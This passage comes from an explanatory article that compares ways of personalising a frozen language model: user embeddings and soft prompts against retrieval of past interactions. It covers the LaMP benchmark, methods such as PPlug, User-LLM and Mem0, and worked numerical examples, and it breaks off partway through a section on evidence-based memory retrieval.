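# Personalising a fixed language model: user embeddings compared with retrieval of past interactions

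## What does it mean to personalise a model without changing it?

A large language model generates text based on its input and its weights, the billions of numbers set during training. Two people who send the same request therefore get much the same answer, even if their preferences and past requests differ. Personalisation means trying to fit the answer to the person. A developer can train separate weights for each user, or keep the weights fixed and add information about the user to the input. A model whose weights are kept fixed is called frozen.

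### The setting

Salemi, Mysore and colleagues (2023), in *LaMP*, gave the problem the form that most later research uses. Each user has a history H, a list of past pairs (x₁, y₁), (x₂, y₂) and so on. Each x is an input, such as a product review, and each y is what the user did with it, such as the number of stars the user gave. A new request x then arrives without its y, and the model has to supply one. Yoon, Park and colleagues (2026), in *Bounded Personas Match Retrieval on Classification but Not Regression*, write the frozen model into this as a function f. With c for whatever the developer computes from the history and places in front of the model, the whole arrangement is

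answer = f(x given c(H, x)).

Since f is the same for everybody, methods differ only in c. The simplest choice is to leave c empty, which gives the unpersonalised model as a baseline.

Take a shopper with 188 old reviews, and a new review whose star rating the model has to guess. Retrieval picks a few of the old reviews, usually those most like the new one, and pastes them into the prompt with their stars. A text profile is a short written summary of the shopper, composed once and placed in every prompt. One of the rules in a profile of the kind that Yoon and colleagues generate reads "if the review mentions a defect but says it still works, score 3". A user embedding is a vector, meaning an ordered list of numbers, that stands for the shopper and that the model reads along with the request. (Papers on LaMP call the stored history itself a "profile", which is easy to confuse with the written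 summary.)

These choices also differ in whether c depends on the request. Retrieval is query-dependent because a new request brings up different old items. The text profile of Yoon and colleagues is the same for every request, so their c(H, x) reduces to c(H). User embeddings can be of either kind. *LLMs + Persona-Plug = Personalized LLMs* (Liu, Zhu and colleagues, 2025) computes the vector afresh for each request and gives more weight to past items that resemble it. *Beyond Retrieval* (Cao, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) combines a part fixed for each user with one that changes with the request. Query-dependence is therefore separate from whether c consists of text or numbers, and an experiment that changes both at once cannot show which made the difference.

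Extra material in a prompt may improve results simply because it contains worked examples of the task, whoever they came from. A wrong-user control checks for this by replacing the user's history or vector in the formula with another person's. Yoon and colleagues keep the inserted text the same length in both cases, so any remaining gain has to come from the right person's data.

A model still counts as "frozen" under this definition if it is trained on user data, as long as its weights are the same for every user. Cao and colleagues, for example, first train their model on pooled data from all users, and later train a further set of shared weights to help it use the vectors.

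### Tokens, vectors and soft prompts

A language model can read a list of numbers as if it were part of a sentence because it processes all text as lists of numbers. Software first cuts the text into tokens, which are words or fragments of words from a fixed list. The model holds a table with one row per token, and each row is a list of numbers, called a vector. In Llama 3.1 8B, the model that Cao and colleagues use, each vector has 4,096 numbers. The model looks up each token's row, which turns a sentence into a sequence of vectors called embeddings. Training adjusts the table so that tokens with similar uses tend to have similar rows. After the lookup, the model computes only with these vectors.

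That arithmetic works on any vector of the right length, including one that matches no row in the table. A soft prompt is a vector, or a short sequence of vectors, that a developer inserts where word vectors would normally go. A training algorithm measures how far the model's answers are from the desired ones and adjusts the numbers in the soft prompt, leaving the model's weights unchanged. Liu and colleagues give their model a trained vector for the task, then one vector for the user, then the vectors for the words of the request. The user vector takes up one token's worth of input, while the text profiles of Yoon and colleagues run to about 250 tokens and each item they retrieve to about 100.

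However, people cannot read a soft prompt or correct a mistake in it by hand, as they can with a text profile. A soft prompt is also specific to the model it was fitted to, because another model has a different embedding table and often uses vectors of a different length. Developers who can only send text to a model cannot insert a soft prompt.

### Why providers prefer one shared model

The alternative is fine-tuning, which continues a model's training on one user's data and produces a new set of weights. A large service can't store a full set for each person, so researchers train an adapter instead, which is a small group of extra weights added to the shared ones. Adapters can still take a lot of storage. In *Does Every User Need a Private LoRA?*, Sui, Malla and colleagues (2026) test private adapters with 4.19 million numbers per user. The adapters in *User as Engram* (2026) would take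 14.2 terabytes for a million users, compared with about 100 gigabytes for the compact per-user store that the paper proposes.

Fourteen terabytes fits on one large hard drive, so storage alone is a weak argument against giving each user a separate adapter. Training is a bigger obstacle. Liu and colleagues take their figure from *Comparing Retrieval-Augmentation and Parameter-Efficient Fine-Tuning* (Salemi and Zamani, 2024), which is about 10,000 hours on an A100, a data-centre graphics processor, to fit adapters for the users of a single benchmark. They put their own method at about 100 hours. They have a reason to favour their own method, but a hundredfold difference would still be large if the figures were somewhat off. Separate adapters also make answering requests slower. A server saves time by running many users' requests through the same weights in one operation, and *Low-Rank Adaptation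 Redux for Large Models* (2026) points out that adapters which differ from user to user cannot be included in that operation.

Private adapters, which are trained separately for each user, share much of their structure. Sui and colleagues trained them for many users and found that 32 directions learned from one group, or 0.8 per cent of the available dimensions, accounted for 54 to 68 per cent of what other users' adapters changed in the model. Much of the computation in per-user training therefore goes on learning the same thing again for each user. Their own system fits only eight numbers to each individual. It applies those numbers inside the model's layers and mixes in shared weight changes chosen for each user, so it falls just outside the frozen setting. It still weakens the argument that per-user adaptation takes too many resources.

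### The LaMP benchmark

Most of the evidence on these methods comes from LaMP (Language Model Personalization), a benchmark of seven tasks that Salemi and colleagues built from existing collections of reviews, articles, papers, emails and tweets. The history sizes below are averages from the version of the benchmark that tests on new users.

| Task | Request | Answer to predict | Items in history | Measure |
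|---|---|---|---|---|
| LaMP-1 | A paper by the user and two possible references | The one the user cited | 91 | Accuracy |
| LaMP-2 (later version) | A film description | The user's tag, out of 15 | 159 | Accuracy, F1 |
| LaMP-3 | A product review by the user | The user's rating, 1 to 5 | 188 | Mean absolute error, root mean square error |
| LaMP-4 | A news article by the user | The user's headline | 287 | ROUGE |
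| LaMP-5 | The abstract of a paper by the user | The paper's title | 90 | ROUGE |
| LaMP-6 | An email by the user | Its subject line | 81 | ROUGE |
| LaMP-7 | A machine's rewording of the user's tweet | The original tweet | 18 | ROUGE |

Many papers report only six of these, because the emails in LaMP-6 are not public.

Accuracy is the share of answers that are exactly right. LaMP's version of F1 averages the scores for each category, so a rare category counts as much as a common one. Ratings need a measure of how far off a guess is, because guessing four stars when the user gave five is a smaller mistake than guessing one. Mean absolute error is the average distance between the guess and the true rating, in stars, and lower is better. Root mean square error squares the distances before averaging, which gives large errors more weight. ROUGE compares a generated text with the one the user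 wrote. ROUGE-1 counts the words they share, and ROUGE-L measures the longest series of words that appears in both in the same order, with gaps allowed.

All of these measures score a prediction of what a user did, and none involves asking the user whether the answer was good. Salemi and colleagues concede that word overlap may not suit personalised text for this reason. A headline that the journalist would have been glad to use can score badly because it shares few words with the published one. Salemi and colleagues also warn that models may have seen much of this public data during training, which could inflate their scores.

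The name "LaMP-2" refers to two different tasks. In the first version of *LaMP*, from April 2023, it meant sorting a journalist's articles into 15 news categories. In a later version it means predicting which of 15 tags a user gave a film. *Personalize Your LLM* (2025) lists the tags, which include "dark comedy", "twist ending" and "thought-provoking". Both tasks have 15 options and use accuracy and F1, so a table of results doesn't show which task was used. Yoon and colleagues use "LaMP-2" for the news task and Liu and colleagues use it for the film task, so their scores on it cannot be compared. With the same model and retrieval method, Cao and colleagues get an accuracy of about 0.80 on news and 0.60 on films. They distinguish the tasks as LaMP-2N for news and LaMP-2M for movies, as *HYDRA* (2024) did before them.

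The two tasks also require different knowledge of the user. The tag a person gives a film depends partly on taste, while the category of a news article depends on the article and where the website filed it. A journalist's history helps with the news task mainly by showing which subjects that journalist covers, so a good score on it is weak evidence that a method has captured anyone's preferences.

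Even papers on the same task may use different data. LaMP has two versions. One splits the data by user, so no test user appears in training. The other splits it by time, using a user's older items as the history and the newest ones as the test. The organisers also don't release the test answers, and some papers, including *Beyond Isolated Behaviors* (2026), report results on the validation set instead.

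### Four things a record can contain

A user's history shows what they did, but their reasons can differ a good deal. We need to distinguish four cases, and a woman who uses an assistant to find recipes can illustrate them.

A user who has not eaten meat for years and always wants recipes without it has a lasting preference, one that holds across occasions and over months. When her train is late one evening and she asks for something she can cook in ten minutes, she has a passing want, which is tied to a moment, a mood or a task and lapses when the occasion ends. In spring she starts to eat fish, and she still does in autumn. This lasting change in her preference is called preference drift. Then her brother borrows her account for a weekend and looks up steak, so the record no longer matches what she wants. This is misreporting, a term that covers deliberate falsehoods as well as accidents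 like this one.

Researchers have mostly focused on the difference between lasting preferences and passing wants. Cao and colleagues take this distinction from recommender systems, the software that suggests films or products, which have long treated "persistent interests" and "transient, context-dependent intents" separately. Training rewards only correct predictions, so naming two components after these categories does not guarantee that each one captures what it is named for.

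An invented user shows why the cases are hard to separate. Ruth is a policy analyst who has sent an assistant 100 requests. She asked for detailed answers in the first 90, spread over many months, and brief ones in the last ten, all sent in a single week that ended with a deadline. Her history H records each request for detail as +1 and each request for brevity as −1, so it contains 90 entries of +1 followed by ten of −1. These scores record the length she asked for, not ratings of the answers. H does not mention the deadline. On the Monday after the deadline, she sends a new request, x, which asks the assistant to explain a new regulation and doesn't specify a length.

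In this example, Ruth likes detail as much as ever and wanted brevity only temporarily. But the same 100 entries would also fit a Ruth who has moved to a job where she will want short answers from now on, which would be drift, or a week in which a colleague was using her account. The right answer on Monday depends on which of these is true, but c depends only on H and x, so it gives the frozen model the same context in every case.

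## How is a user turned into a vector that a fixed model can read?

A user's history is a list of texts, ratings or clicks, while a frozen model accepts only vectors of one particular length. To represent Ruth with a user embedding, a developer has to convert her 100 requests into numbers that make the model's answers suit her better, which nobody can do by hand.

As with any soft prompt, a training algorithm finds the numbers in a user's vector. It works backwards through the frozen model to calculate how a small change to each number would alter the probability of a known correct answer. It then adjusts either the vector itself or the network that produced it to raise that probability.

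*Prefix-Tuning* (2021) suggested training the vectors directly, with a separate set for each user. A service could add or delete one user's vectors without affecting anyone else's, and could still process many users' requests in one batch. But each new user would need a separate training run. Most later methods instead train one shared network, called an encoder, that computes vectors from any user's history.

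### Encoders that take in the whole history

Researchers at Google published three such encoders in 2024. In *User Embedding Model for Personalized Language Prompting*, Doddapaneni, Sayana and colleagues (2024) predicted which film genres a person likes from the films they have rated. For each film, a ready-made text encoder produces one vector for the title and genre, one for the rating and one for the description, and the system joins the three into one. The sequence of film vectors then goes through a small transformer (the type of network language models use) with three layers and 65 million weights. A final layer changes each vector to the length the language model expects. Fifty films become 50 soft-prompt vectors, whereas the same films written out as text take nearly 16,000 tokens.

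Doddapaneni and colleagues trained the language model together with the encoder. In *PERSOMA*, Hebert, Sayana and colleagues (2024) tested a frozen language model on the same task, using PaLM 2 XXS, the smallest model in Google's PaLM 2 family. They trained only a network connecting the text encoder to the language model, plus 20 vectors that describe the task. Freezing the language model lowered F1 only slightly, from 0.569 to 0.541 with 50 films.

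That result came from a connecting network that converts each film separately. Hebert and colleagues also tried a Perceiver, a network that compresses any number of items into a fixed number of vectors, in this case 20. It shortened the input from about 130 tokens to 100, but F1 with the frozen model fell to 0.339. They suggest that 20 vectors may be too few to represent 50 films.

Ning, Liu and colleagues (2024) start from catalogue numbers instead of text in *USER-LLM*. Each film, genre and rating has an entry in a table of trainable vectors, and a six-layer transformer reads the sequence of events. They first train this transformer on its own to predict the next item in people's histories. An item missing from the catalogue has no vector, so the service has to extend the table whenever new films arrive.

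User-LLM also connects the user's vectors to the language model differently. In ordinary attention, the model gives each vector in the sequence a weight at every token and mixes in their weighted average. Cross-attention does the same with vectors from outside the sequence, which here are the user's. If O is what a layer has computed for the request and E is the set of user vectors, one version of the step is

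O ← O + tanh(α) · CrossAttn(O, E, E).

O determines the weights, and E supplies the vectors they apply to. The number α is trained and starts at zero. Since tanh(0) = 0, the model at first behaves exactly as it did before. Ning and colleagues found that cross-attention did better than a soft prompt on most tasks. However, it needs extra operations between the model's layers, while a soft prompt only changes the input.

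They tried four training schemes, two of which keep the language model's weights fixed. Their main results come from a scheme that trains everything, but the results with a frozen language model are close if the encoder is trained. On film data, the top guess for the next film was right 5.5 per cent of the time with everything trained and 5.0 per cent with only the language model frozen. It was right 2.3 per cent of the time when the encoder was frozen too and only the layers connecting it to the language model were trained.

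Ning and colleagues report "inference speedups" of 21.9 times for a history of 50 events and 78.1 times for 200, but these are estimates of the computation saved, not timings. User-LLM compresses a history of any length into 32 vectors, while the same history as text takes 700 tokens for 50 events and 2,500 for 200. The reported speedups are the ratios 700/32 and 2,500/32. This estimate assumes that computation is proportional to the number of tokens, and it ignores the encoder because the encoder is small.

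These savings are also relative to pasting the entire history into the prompt, which retrieval is designed to avoid. At 14 tokens per event, retrieving five events would add 70 tokens, only about twice as many as User-LLM's 32 vectors.

None of the three encoders needs training for a new user. The service runs the encoder over the user's history and can keep the result until the history grows.

### PPlug: one vector, weighted by the request

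Most of these encoders give the language model many vectors per user and rely on its attention to select the relevant ones. PPlug, a method from Liu and colleagues, does the selection first and then gives the language model a single user vector.

A text encoder converts each past item into a vector hᵢ, and another converts the new request into a vector x. PPlug scores each past item by the dot product x·hᵢ, which multiplies the two vectors number by number and adds up the results. The score is high when the vectors point in similar directions. A function called softmax turns the scores into positive weights that add up to one:

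wᵢ = exp(x·hᵢ) / Σₖ exp(x·hₖ).

A two-layer network, Proj, converts each hᵢ into the form that the language model takes, and the user vector is the weighted sum

P = Σᵢ wᵢ Proj(hᵢ).

Training on all users' data adjusts Proj and the encoder for requests, as well as the task vector that precedes P in the input. The language model and the encoder for past items stay fixed. The encoders add about 220 million weights, which Liu and colleagues put at 3.1 per cent of a seven-billion-weight model. Adding a new user again requires no training. Because the encoder for past items is fixed, the service can encode each item once and store the result. It then computes a new weighted sum for each request.

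Suppose a shopper has reviewed a kettle (two stars), a cookbook (four) and a novel (five). This example uses vectors of two numbers, one for kitchen goods and one for books, though real encoders produce vectors with hundreds. The shopper now reviews a toaster, with x = (1, 0), and later a thriller, with x = (0, 1).

| Past review | Stars | hᵢ | Score for toaster | Weight for toaster | Score for thriller | Weight for thriller |
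|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Kettle | 2 | (2, 0) | 2 | 0.665 | 0 | 0.090 |
| Cookbook | 4 | (1, 1) | 1 | 0.245 | 1 | 0.245 |
| Novel | 5 | (0, 2) | 0 | 0.090 | 2 | 0.665 |

For the toaster, the exponentials of the scores are 7.39, 2.72 and 1, which add up to 11.11, so the kettle's weight is 7.39/11.11 = 0.665. To keep the arithmetic short, let Proj reduce each review to its stars. Then

P(toaster) = 0.665 × 2 + 0.245 × 4 + 0.090 × 5 = 2.76

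P(thriller) = 0.090 × 2 + 0.245 × 4 + 0.665 × 5 = 4.49.

PPlug's user vector depends on the query as well as the user's history. The same history can produce a vector that describes a harsh reviewer when the request is about a toaster and a generous one when it is about a thriller.

It is also a soft form of retrieval. Retrieving only the best match for the toaster would mean weights of 1, 0 and 0. If the scores were ten times as large, softmax would nearly do this, giving the kettle more than 0.9999 of the weight. If the scores were all equal, each review would get a third of the weight, and P would be 3.67 for every request. Training can move PPlug anywhere between these extremes because it adjusts the encoder that produces x. Liu and colleagues write that PPlug can "mimic the retrieval manipulation".

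Retrieved text would still give the model more information, such as that the two stars were for a kettle and perhaps that the handle got too hot. PPlug passes on only the blend, and many different histories could produce 2.76. The blend also contains no dates. Shuffling the history leaves P unchanged, so an item from last week gets no more weight than one from five years ago unless its content is more similar to the request.

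Liu and colleagues say PPlug's advantage over retrieval is that it uses the whole history instead of a few selected items. But in a long history, the one relevant item can receive little weight. If a relevant review scores 2 and two others score 0, the relevant one gets 79 per cent of the weight. With 187 others at 0, which matches the average history in LaMP's rating task, it gets under 4 per cent. It would have to score about 5.2 higher than the others to get half the weight.

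### Reusing a vector that the service already has

Many services already hold a vector for each customer because their recommender systems need one. Huber, Fazelnia and colleagues (2025), in *Embedding-to-Prefix*, who work at Spotify, convert such a vector into a single soft token. In their tests on a streaming service, they start from 120 numbers that summarise a customer's listening and that the service keeps up to date. If v is this vector, the soft token p is

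p = LayerNorm(ReLU(W₁v)) W₂ + b.

W₁ and W₂ are tables of numbers that multiply the vector, ReLU replaces negative values with zero, and LayerNorm rescales the result. The vector b is the same for every user. Training adjusts only W₁, W₂ and b, leaving the language model, LLaMA-3.2-3B, and the recommender's vectors unchanged. Adding a new listener takes almost no extra work once the recommender has a vector for them. Huber and colleagues expect to retrain the projection only if the service's vectors change substantially as a group.

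The weakness is that the vector was made for another purpose. A summary of someone's listening won't necessarily record whether they like long answers, and the projection cannot recover information that the vector lacks. Huber and colleagues list this dependence on the original vector as a limitation.

Another problem is that all users share b, so training can use it to store general lessons about the task that are unrelated to the individual. Huber and colleagues checked for this with a wrong-user control on Persona-Chat, a collection of conversations between people playing assigned characters. Perplexity, which is lower the better a model predicts a text, was 45.4 without a prefix, 24.7 with the right character's vector and 26.6 with a random character's vector. About nine-tenths of the improvement therefore did not depend on having the right person. On a task of writing news headlines,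 by contrast, a random reader's vector gave almost none of the improvement.

### Fitting a vector through the frozen model

*Personality Latents* (Cho and Cheong, 2026) returns to fitting each person's vector directly and builds a safeguard against generic prefixes into the training. The aim is for a frozen model, Qwen2.5-3B-Instruct, to answer questions as a particular person would, using that person's forum posts or essays as the history. The method targets personality as it shows in writing rather than preferences about answers.

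Each person i in the training data has a vector zᵢ of 128 numbers, which starts out random. A shared network turns zᵢ into 24 soft-prompt vectors. The main part of the training objective is a reconstruction loss,

L_rec = average of −log p(x | t, zᵢ) over the person's posts x,

where t is the prompt. The loss is large when the model gives a low probability to what the person really wrote, so reducing it moves zᵢ towards values that make those posts more likely.

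On its own, this could produce one generic prefix that helps with everybody's posts. Cho and Cheong therefore add a margin loss, which compares the person's own vector with that of someone else, j:

L_margin = max(0, m − NLL(x | zⱼ) + NLL(x | zᵢ)).

NLL is the same negative log-probability as before, and m is 0.15. If a post has an NLL of 2.50 with its author's vector and 2.55 with another person's, the gap is 0.05 and the penalty is 0.10. Once the gap reaches 0.15, the penalty disappears. A prefix that ignores z produces no gap, so its penalty is always the full 0.15. The penalty therefore acts as a wrong-user control during training. Another term in the objective penalises large values in z, because very long vectors made the generated text worse.

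In preliminary tests, Cho and Cheong found that an encoder did no better at producing the vectors than principal component analysis, a standard statistical method for compressing data. Weak results with an encoder are also hard to interpret, because they could mean either that 128 numbers can't represent a person or that the encoder fails to find the right 128. Fitting the vectors directly first rules out the second explanation for people in the training data.

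People outside the training data have no fitted vector, so Cho and Cheong train an encoder alongside the rest of the system. It takes up to 32 of a person's posts and predicts zᵢ, and its loss is the squared distance between the prediction and the fitted vector. For a new person, a service can use the prediction directly or refine it over 60 steps, each of which adjusts the vector's 128 numbers to make four of the person's posts more likely. The language model and the shared network stay fixed during refinement.

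Refinement takes about 30 seconds per person on one graphics processor, after an initial training run of 17 hours. Refining vectors for a million people would take about 8,300 processor hours, which is a substantial amount of computing for a large service. Refinement also changes the vector considerably: the cosine similarity between the encoder's prediction and the refined vector averages 0.635, where 1 means the same direction and 0 means a right angle. Refined vectors conveyed people's Myers-Briggs personality types better than the encoder's predictions did, but results on two other collections of writing were mixed.

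The 128 numbers are less tied to one language model than a soft prompt is. Cho and Cheong kept the vectors fixed and trained a new connecting network for Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct. They measured AUC, the chance that a scorer ranks someone with a trait above someone without it, where 0.5 is guessing. Llama reached 0.592 with the right person's vector and 0.492 with a wrong one, while the original model had reached 0.75 or more. Some of the information carried over, but the 95 per cent interval for the difference between right and wrong vectors runs from 0.002 to 0.198, so the effect could be very small.

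The vectors also encode much besides personality. They are trained to help predict a person's posts, so they can include that person's favourite topics and vocabulary. Cho and Cheong found no statistically significant correlation between any Myers-Briggs trait and any of the ten directions in which people's vectors vary most.

### Describing a user by the difference from other users

Another way to keep shared information out of a user vector is to subtract it. Qiu, Shi and colleagues (2025), in *Latent Inter-User Difference Modeling for LLM Personalization*, do this for people who write product reviews. Their method, DEP (Difference-aware Embedding-based Personalization), retrieves some of the user's past reviews and finds what other people wrote about the same products. If e is the vector of the user's review and e₁ to eₘ are the vectors of the others, the difference vector is

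d = (1/m) Σⱼ (e − eⱼ),

which equals the user's vector minus the average of the others. Suppose a viewer calls a film "good" and everyone else calls it a masterpiece. Her review on its own is favourable, but the difference shows that she liked the film less than most people did.

DEP keeps both e and d because the difference is hard to interpret without the review it belongs to. A sparse autoencoder reduces each vector to its most useful features. This network compresses a vector while keeping most of the compressed values close to zero. A projection then turns the results into two soft-prompt vectors per retrieved review. Training adjusts the autoencoder and the projection through a frozen Qwen2.5 model. The prompt also contains the user's original reviews as text, so DEP combines retrieval with vectors rather than storing one vector per user.

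Adding a new user requires no training here either, but the service has to encode other people's reviews as well as the user's own. The method also depends on many people responding to the same things. It works for the books, films and CDs that Qiu and colleagues use, but would work less well for Ruth, because few other people will have asked an assistant about the same regulation in similar words.

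### Stored and query-dependent vectors

The table compares what each method gives the language model. It includes Cao and colleagues' system, which adds a stored part to a query-dependent part.

| Method | What the model receives | Does it change with the request? | What a new user costs |
|---|---|---|---|
| User Embedding Model, PERSOMA | One vector per past item, or 20 in all with a Perceiver | No | One pass through the encoder |
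| User-LLM | 32 vectors in the main cost comparison, by cross-attention | No | One pass through the encoder |
| PPlug | One vector | Yes | One encoding per past item |
| Embedding-to-Prefix | One vector | No | A small calculation, if the service already has a vector |
| Personality Latents | 24 vectors, computed from 128 stored numbers | No | One pass through the encoder, or about 30 seconds of fitting |
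| DEP | Two vectors per retrieved review, and text | Only if different reviews are retrieved | Encoding of the user's reviews and other people's |
| Cao and colleagues | Eight vectors | Partly | Training of the stored part; the other part works at once |

With Embedding-to-Prefix or Personality Latents, our shopper would have the same vector for the toaster and the thriller. The answers could still differ, because the frozen model also receives the request. A vector with enough numbers can record that someone is hard on kitchen goods and generous to novels, and the model can use whichever part is relevant. But the vector has to contain all of this before the next request is known. PPlug makes a new vector for each request, so it can leave the kettle out almost entirely for the thriller and include it for the next appliance.

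To do this, the service has to keep a vector for each past item. Cao and colleagues calculate that 500 past items take up about 4.1 megabytes per user, while the eight stored vectors for the same user need about 66 kilobytes at the same precision. On their hardware, weighting 1,000 past items and producing the query-dependent part took only about one millisecond, while the language model took 108 milliseconds to produce its first token from a typical long prompt.

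In Cao and colleagues' system, query-dependent vectors also help with new users. A user who was absent from training has no stored part, but the shared network can still compute the other part of the vector from their history. The stored part can be trained later, when there is more data. A user with no history gets the unpersonalised model.

### Why a short history produces an average user

An encoder that serves everyone has to make a guess when a history is short, and the safest guess is close to the average user. This follows from how training scores its mistakes. Suppose that people's taste for detailed answers varies around an average of zero with a variance of 1. Each request reveals a person's taste with a random error whose variance is 4, because moods and tasks vary too. If both follow a normal distribution, the guess with the smallest expected squared error after n requests is

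guess = n/(n + 4) × average of the n requests.

After one request, the guess moves only a fifth of the way from the average user to what the request suggests. It moves halfway after four requests and 96 per cent of the way after 100. A user with unusual tastes and only one request will therefore get a vector fairly close to the average user's.

Cho and Cheong's encoder is trained on squared error, so this reasoning applies to it directly. Its best prediction is the average of the fitted vectors of everyone who could have written the given posts. A small number of posts could have come from many different people, whose average vector is near the middle. The other encoders are trained to predict users' answers, so the formula doesn't hold exactly for them. But training still adds up the errors over all users, and a guess far from the middle based on one item is wrong more often than a guess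 close to it.

This caution is correct on average and suits a service meant to minimise total errors, but it makes predictions worse for new users with unusual tastes. I have not seen this effect measured directly. The low cosine similarity in Cho and Cheong's results is not enough to show whether it occurs, because every person in their data had at least eight posts. Cosine similarity also ignores vector length, so it would not detect a prediction that had the right direction but was too close to zero.

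PPlug's weights always add up to one, so P does not directly record how many items are in the user's history. A single review and 100 identical copies of it produce exactly the same P, although the 100 copies would be much stronger evidence of a habit. Training can make PPlug personalise less strongly in general, but PPlug cannot adjust that strength to the length of the history.

Fitting a vector to one person can instead lead to overfitting when that person has few posts. Cho and Cheong's 60 refinement steps use four posts each, for 240 uses in total. Each post is therefore used about four times for someone with 64 posts but 30 times for someone with eight, and the vector may begin to fit accidental features of those eight posts. Starting from the encoder's prediction and penalising large values both limit this, but they also keep some of the pull towards the average.

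Retrieval treats a short history differently because it has no averaging step. If Ruth had sent only one earlier request, the prompt could include it word for word.

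## How does retrieval choose which past interactions the model sees?

When Ruth's history contains 100 earlier requests, retrieval has to leave most of them out, because long prompts take more computation to process and irrelevant text can make the answers worse. Salemi and colleagues divide the work into three steps, and most later systems keep this design. First, a query function turns the new request into a search query. In LaMP, it returns the request unchanged. A retriever then scores every stored item against the query and returns the k highest-scoring items. Finally, a prompt function combines those items and the request into one prompt, which the frozen model answers.

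For product reviews, the prompt function turns each retrieved item into a phrase such as '2 is the score for "The handle gets too hot"'. It joins several phrases with "and" and puts the new review at the end. These phrases are the model's only information about the shopper, so its output depends heavily on how the retriever scores the items.

### Matching words, topics or dates

BM25, a formula that search engines have used since the 1990s, counts shared words. Its score for a past item d is a sum over the words of the request:

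score(d) = Σ IDF · f(k₁ + 1) / (f + k₁(1 − b + b·L/L̄)).

Here f is the number of times the word occurs in d, L is the length of d, and L̄ is the average length of an item. IDF (inverse document frequency) makes rare words count for more. If n of N items contain a word, a common version is log((N − n + 0.5)/(n + 0.5)). Suppose Ruth's new request is about a pesticide regulation, and 40 of her 100 earlier requests contain "regulation" while two contain "pesticide". "Regulation" has a weight of 0.40 and "pesticide" has a weight of 3.67, so a match on "pesticide" counts about nine times as much. The constants k₁ and b limit the effects of repetition and length. With k₁ at 1.5, a word that occurs ten times in an item of average length counts only 2.2 times as much as a word that occurs once.

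BM25 does not match a past request about "weedkiller" if the current request uses a different word. Dense retrieval can find it because it compares encoded vectors instead of words. Like PPlug, it scores items by the dot product of these vectors, but it then selects the few highest-scoring items instead of blending them all. Salemi and colleagues use Contriever, a ready-made encoder for dense retrieval. Texts on the same topic get similar vectors, so two requests about pesticides can have similar vectors even if one asks for ten pages and the other for two sentences.

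Recency returns the latest items without comparing them with the query, so every request brings up the same items until the history grows. If k is 4, Ruth's prompt on Monday contains four requests from the week of the deadline, all asking for brevity. BM25 and dense retrieval return her past requests about pesticides, which are more likely to come from the 90 earlier requests for detail. None of these rules is based on the length she wants now, so the length she gets depends on which topics she happened to raise in which week.

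On LaMP, the best retrieval method varied by task. Dense retrieval did better than BM25 at predicting citations, while BM25 did better on email subject lines, perhaps because people reuse exact names and phrases in them. Retrieving more items usually helped, though it made results worse on some tasks.

### Training the retriever on the model's answers

A search engine can learn from clicks which results people found useful, but a user's history has no such labels, because nobody records which old review would help a language model guess the next rating. In *Optimization Methods for Personalizing Large Language Models through Retrieval Augmentation*, Salemi, Kallumadi and Zamani (2024) create these labels by putting one past item at a time into the prompt of a frozen FlanT5-XXL model and measuring how good the answer is. They then train the retriever, which starts out as Contriever, to prefer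 items that lead to good answers.

Their first method, ROPG-RL, uses reinforcement learning. It turns the retriever's scores into probabilities with a softmax and draws an item d. The reward is

reward(d) = Eval(answer with d) − Eval(answer with d₀),

where Eval is the task's measure of quality and d₀ is the item that the untrained retriever would have chosen. Take the shopper's toaster review, and suppose the true rating is two stars. The worst possible guess, five, is off by three. If the untrained retriever picks the cookbook review and the model guesses three stars, the answer is off by one and scores (3 − 1)/3 = 0.67. If the kettle review leads to a guess of two stars, the answer scores 1. The reward for choosing the kettle is therefore 0.33, and training makes that choice more likely.

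ROPG-KD, the second method, compares the items with each other. It computes a target probability for each of 16 candidates, proportional to exp(Eval), and trains the retriever to match these targets. One advantage is that a request doesn't count as a failure when no item helps. However, the targets are rather flat, because Eval lies between 0 and 1. If only one candidate produces a correct answer, that candidate's target is just e/(e + 15), about 15 per cent, against 5.6 per cent for each of the others.

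Both methods evaluate items one at a time, but the prompt contains four items at test time. Two reviews that each help alone may be redundant together. Salemi, Kallumadi and Zamani tried drawing several items during training and found little or no improvement.

They also tested whether a system should use the same retriever for every request. For each input, they recorded which of six options gave the best answer: no retrieval, BM25, recency, Contriever, ROPG-RL or ROPG-KD. No option dominated. Depending on the task, recency had between 15 and 18 per cent of the wins, and no retrieval had between 8.5 and 18 per cent. An even split would give each option 16.7 per cent, but some of the evenness comes from ties, which count as a win for every tied option. On film tags, simple untrained rules for choosing a retriever picked a winning option more than 90 per cent of the time, which would be very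 hard if there were usually only one. On news headlines, the rules picked a winning option about 40 per cent of the time, so the choice matters more there.

Another network, RSPG, learns to make this choice for each request. One version takes the six candidate prompts as input, and the other also takes the model's answer to each. The second version did best on six of LaMP's seven tasks, and in most cases its gain over the trained retrievers was larger than their gain over Contriever. It also requires the model to generate six answers per request. Because it has the answers before choosing, some of its gain may come from recognising a good answer rather than from finding the right part of a user's history.

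### Storing facts instead of exchanges

Conversations are harder to search than reviews because a user may mention a diet only once in hours of talk about programming. *Mem0* (Chhikara, Khant and colleagues, 2025) describes a system that rewrites the history as short facts, then searches those facts.

After each exchange, a language model (GPT-4o-mini in their tests) reads the new pair of messages, the ten messages before it and a running summary of the conversation. It extracts facts worth keeping. For each new fact, the system uses vector similarity to find the ten closest facts already in the store and shows them to the model, which chooses one of four operations:

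| Operation | When the model should choose it | Example from the recipe user |
|---|---|---|
| ADD | No stored fact says the same thing | "Has a sister", mentioned for the first time |
| UPDATE | The new fact adds detail to a stored one | "Has a sister" becomes "has a sister who bakes" |
| DELETE | The new fact contradicts a stored one | "Eats no fish" goes when she says she now eats it |
| NOOP | The store needs no change | She mentions her sister again |

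A variant stores the facts as a graph, with people, places and things as nodes and relations such as "prefers" as links between them. When it finds a contradiction, it marks the old link as invalid but keeps it, so it can still reason about the past.

Mem0 combines retrieval with a text profile. It selects a few stored items for each request, but a model has already summarised the exchanges behind them, before the later request was available. Suppose a user mentions that her train was late and asks for a ten-minute recipe. If the model stores this as "prefers quick recipes", retrieval would later return that preference without the late train. A raw exchange would at least preserve the circumstances she mentioned.

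Chhikara and colleagues report that Mem0 uses over 90 per cent fewer tokens than putting the full conversation in the prompt, and that it scores 26 per cent higher than OpenAI's memory system when a language model judges the answers. They tested it on LoCoMo, which has ten long conversations and about 200 questions on each. LoCoMo mostly measures whether a system can recall what people said, which is only part of knowing what they prefer.

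### Scoring a past message by the evidence it adds

All the systems so far, apart from the trained retrievers and recency, look for past items that resemble the request. Qin, Li and colleagues (2026), in *Memory Retrieval for Changing Preferences*, argue that resemblance measures the wrong thing, since a message can be on the right topic and say nothing about the answer. They score a past message d by how much it raises the probability of the right answer y to the request x:

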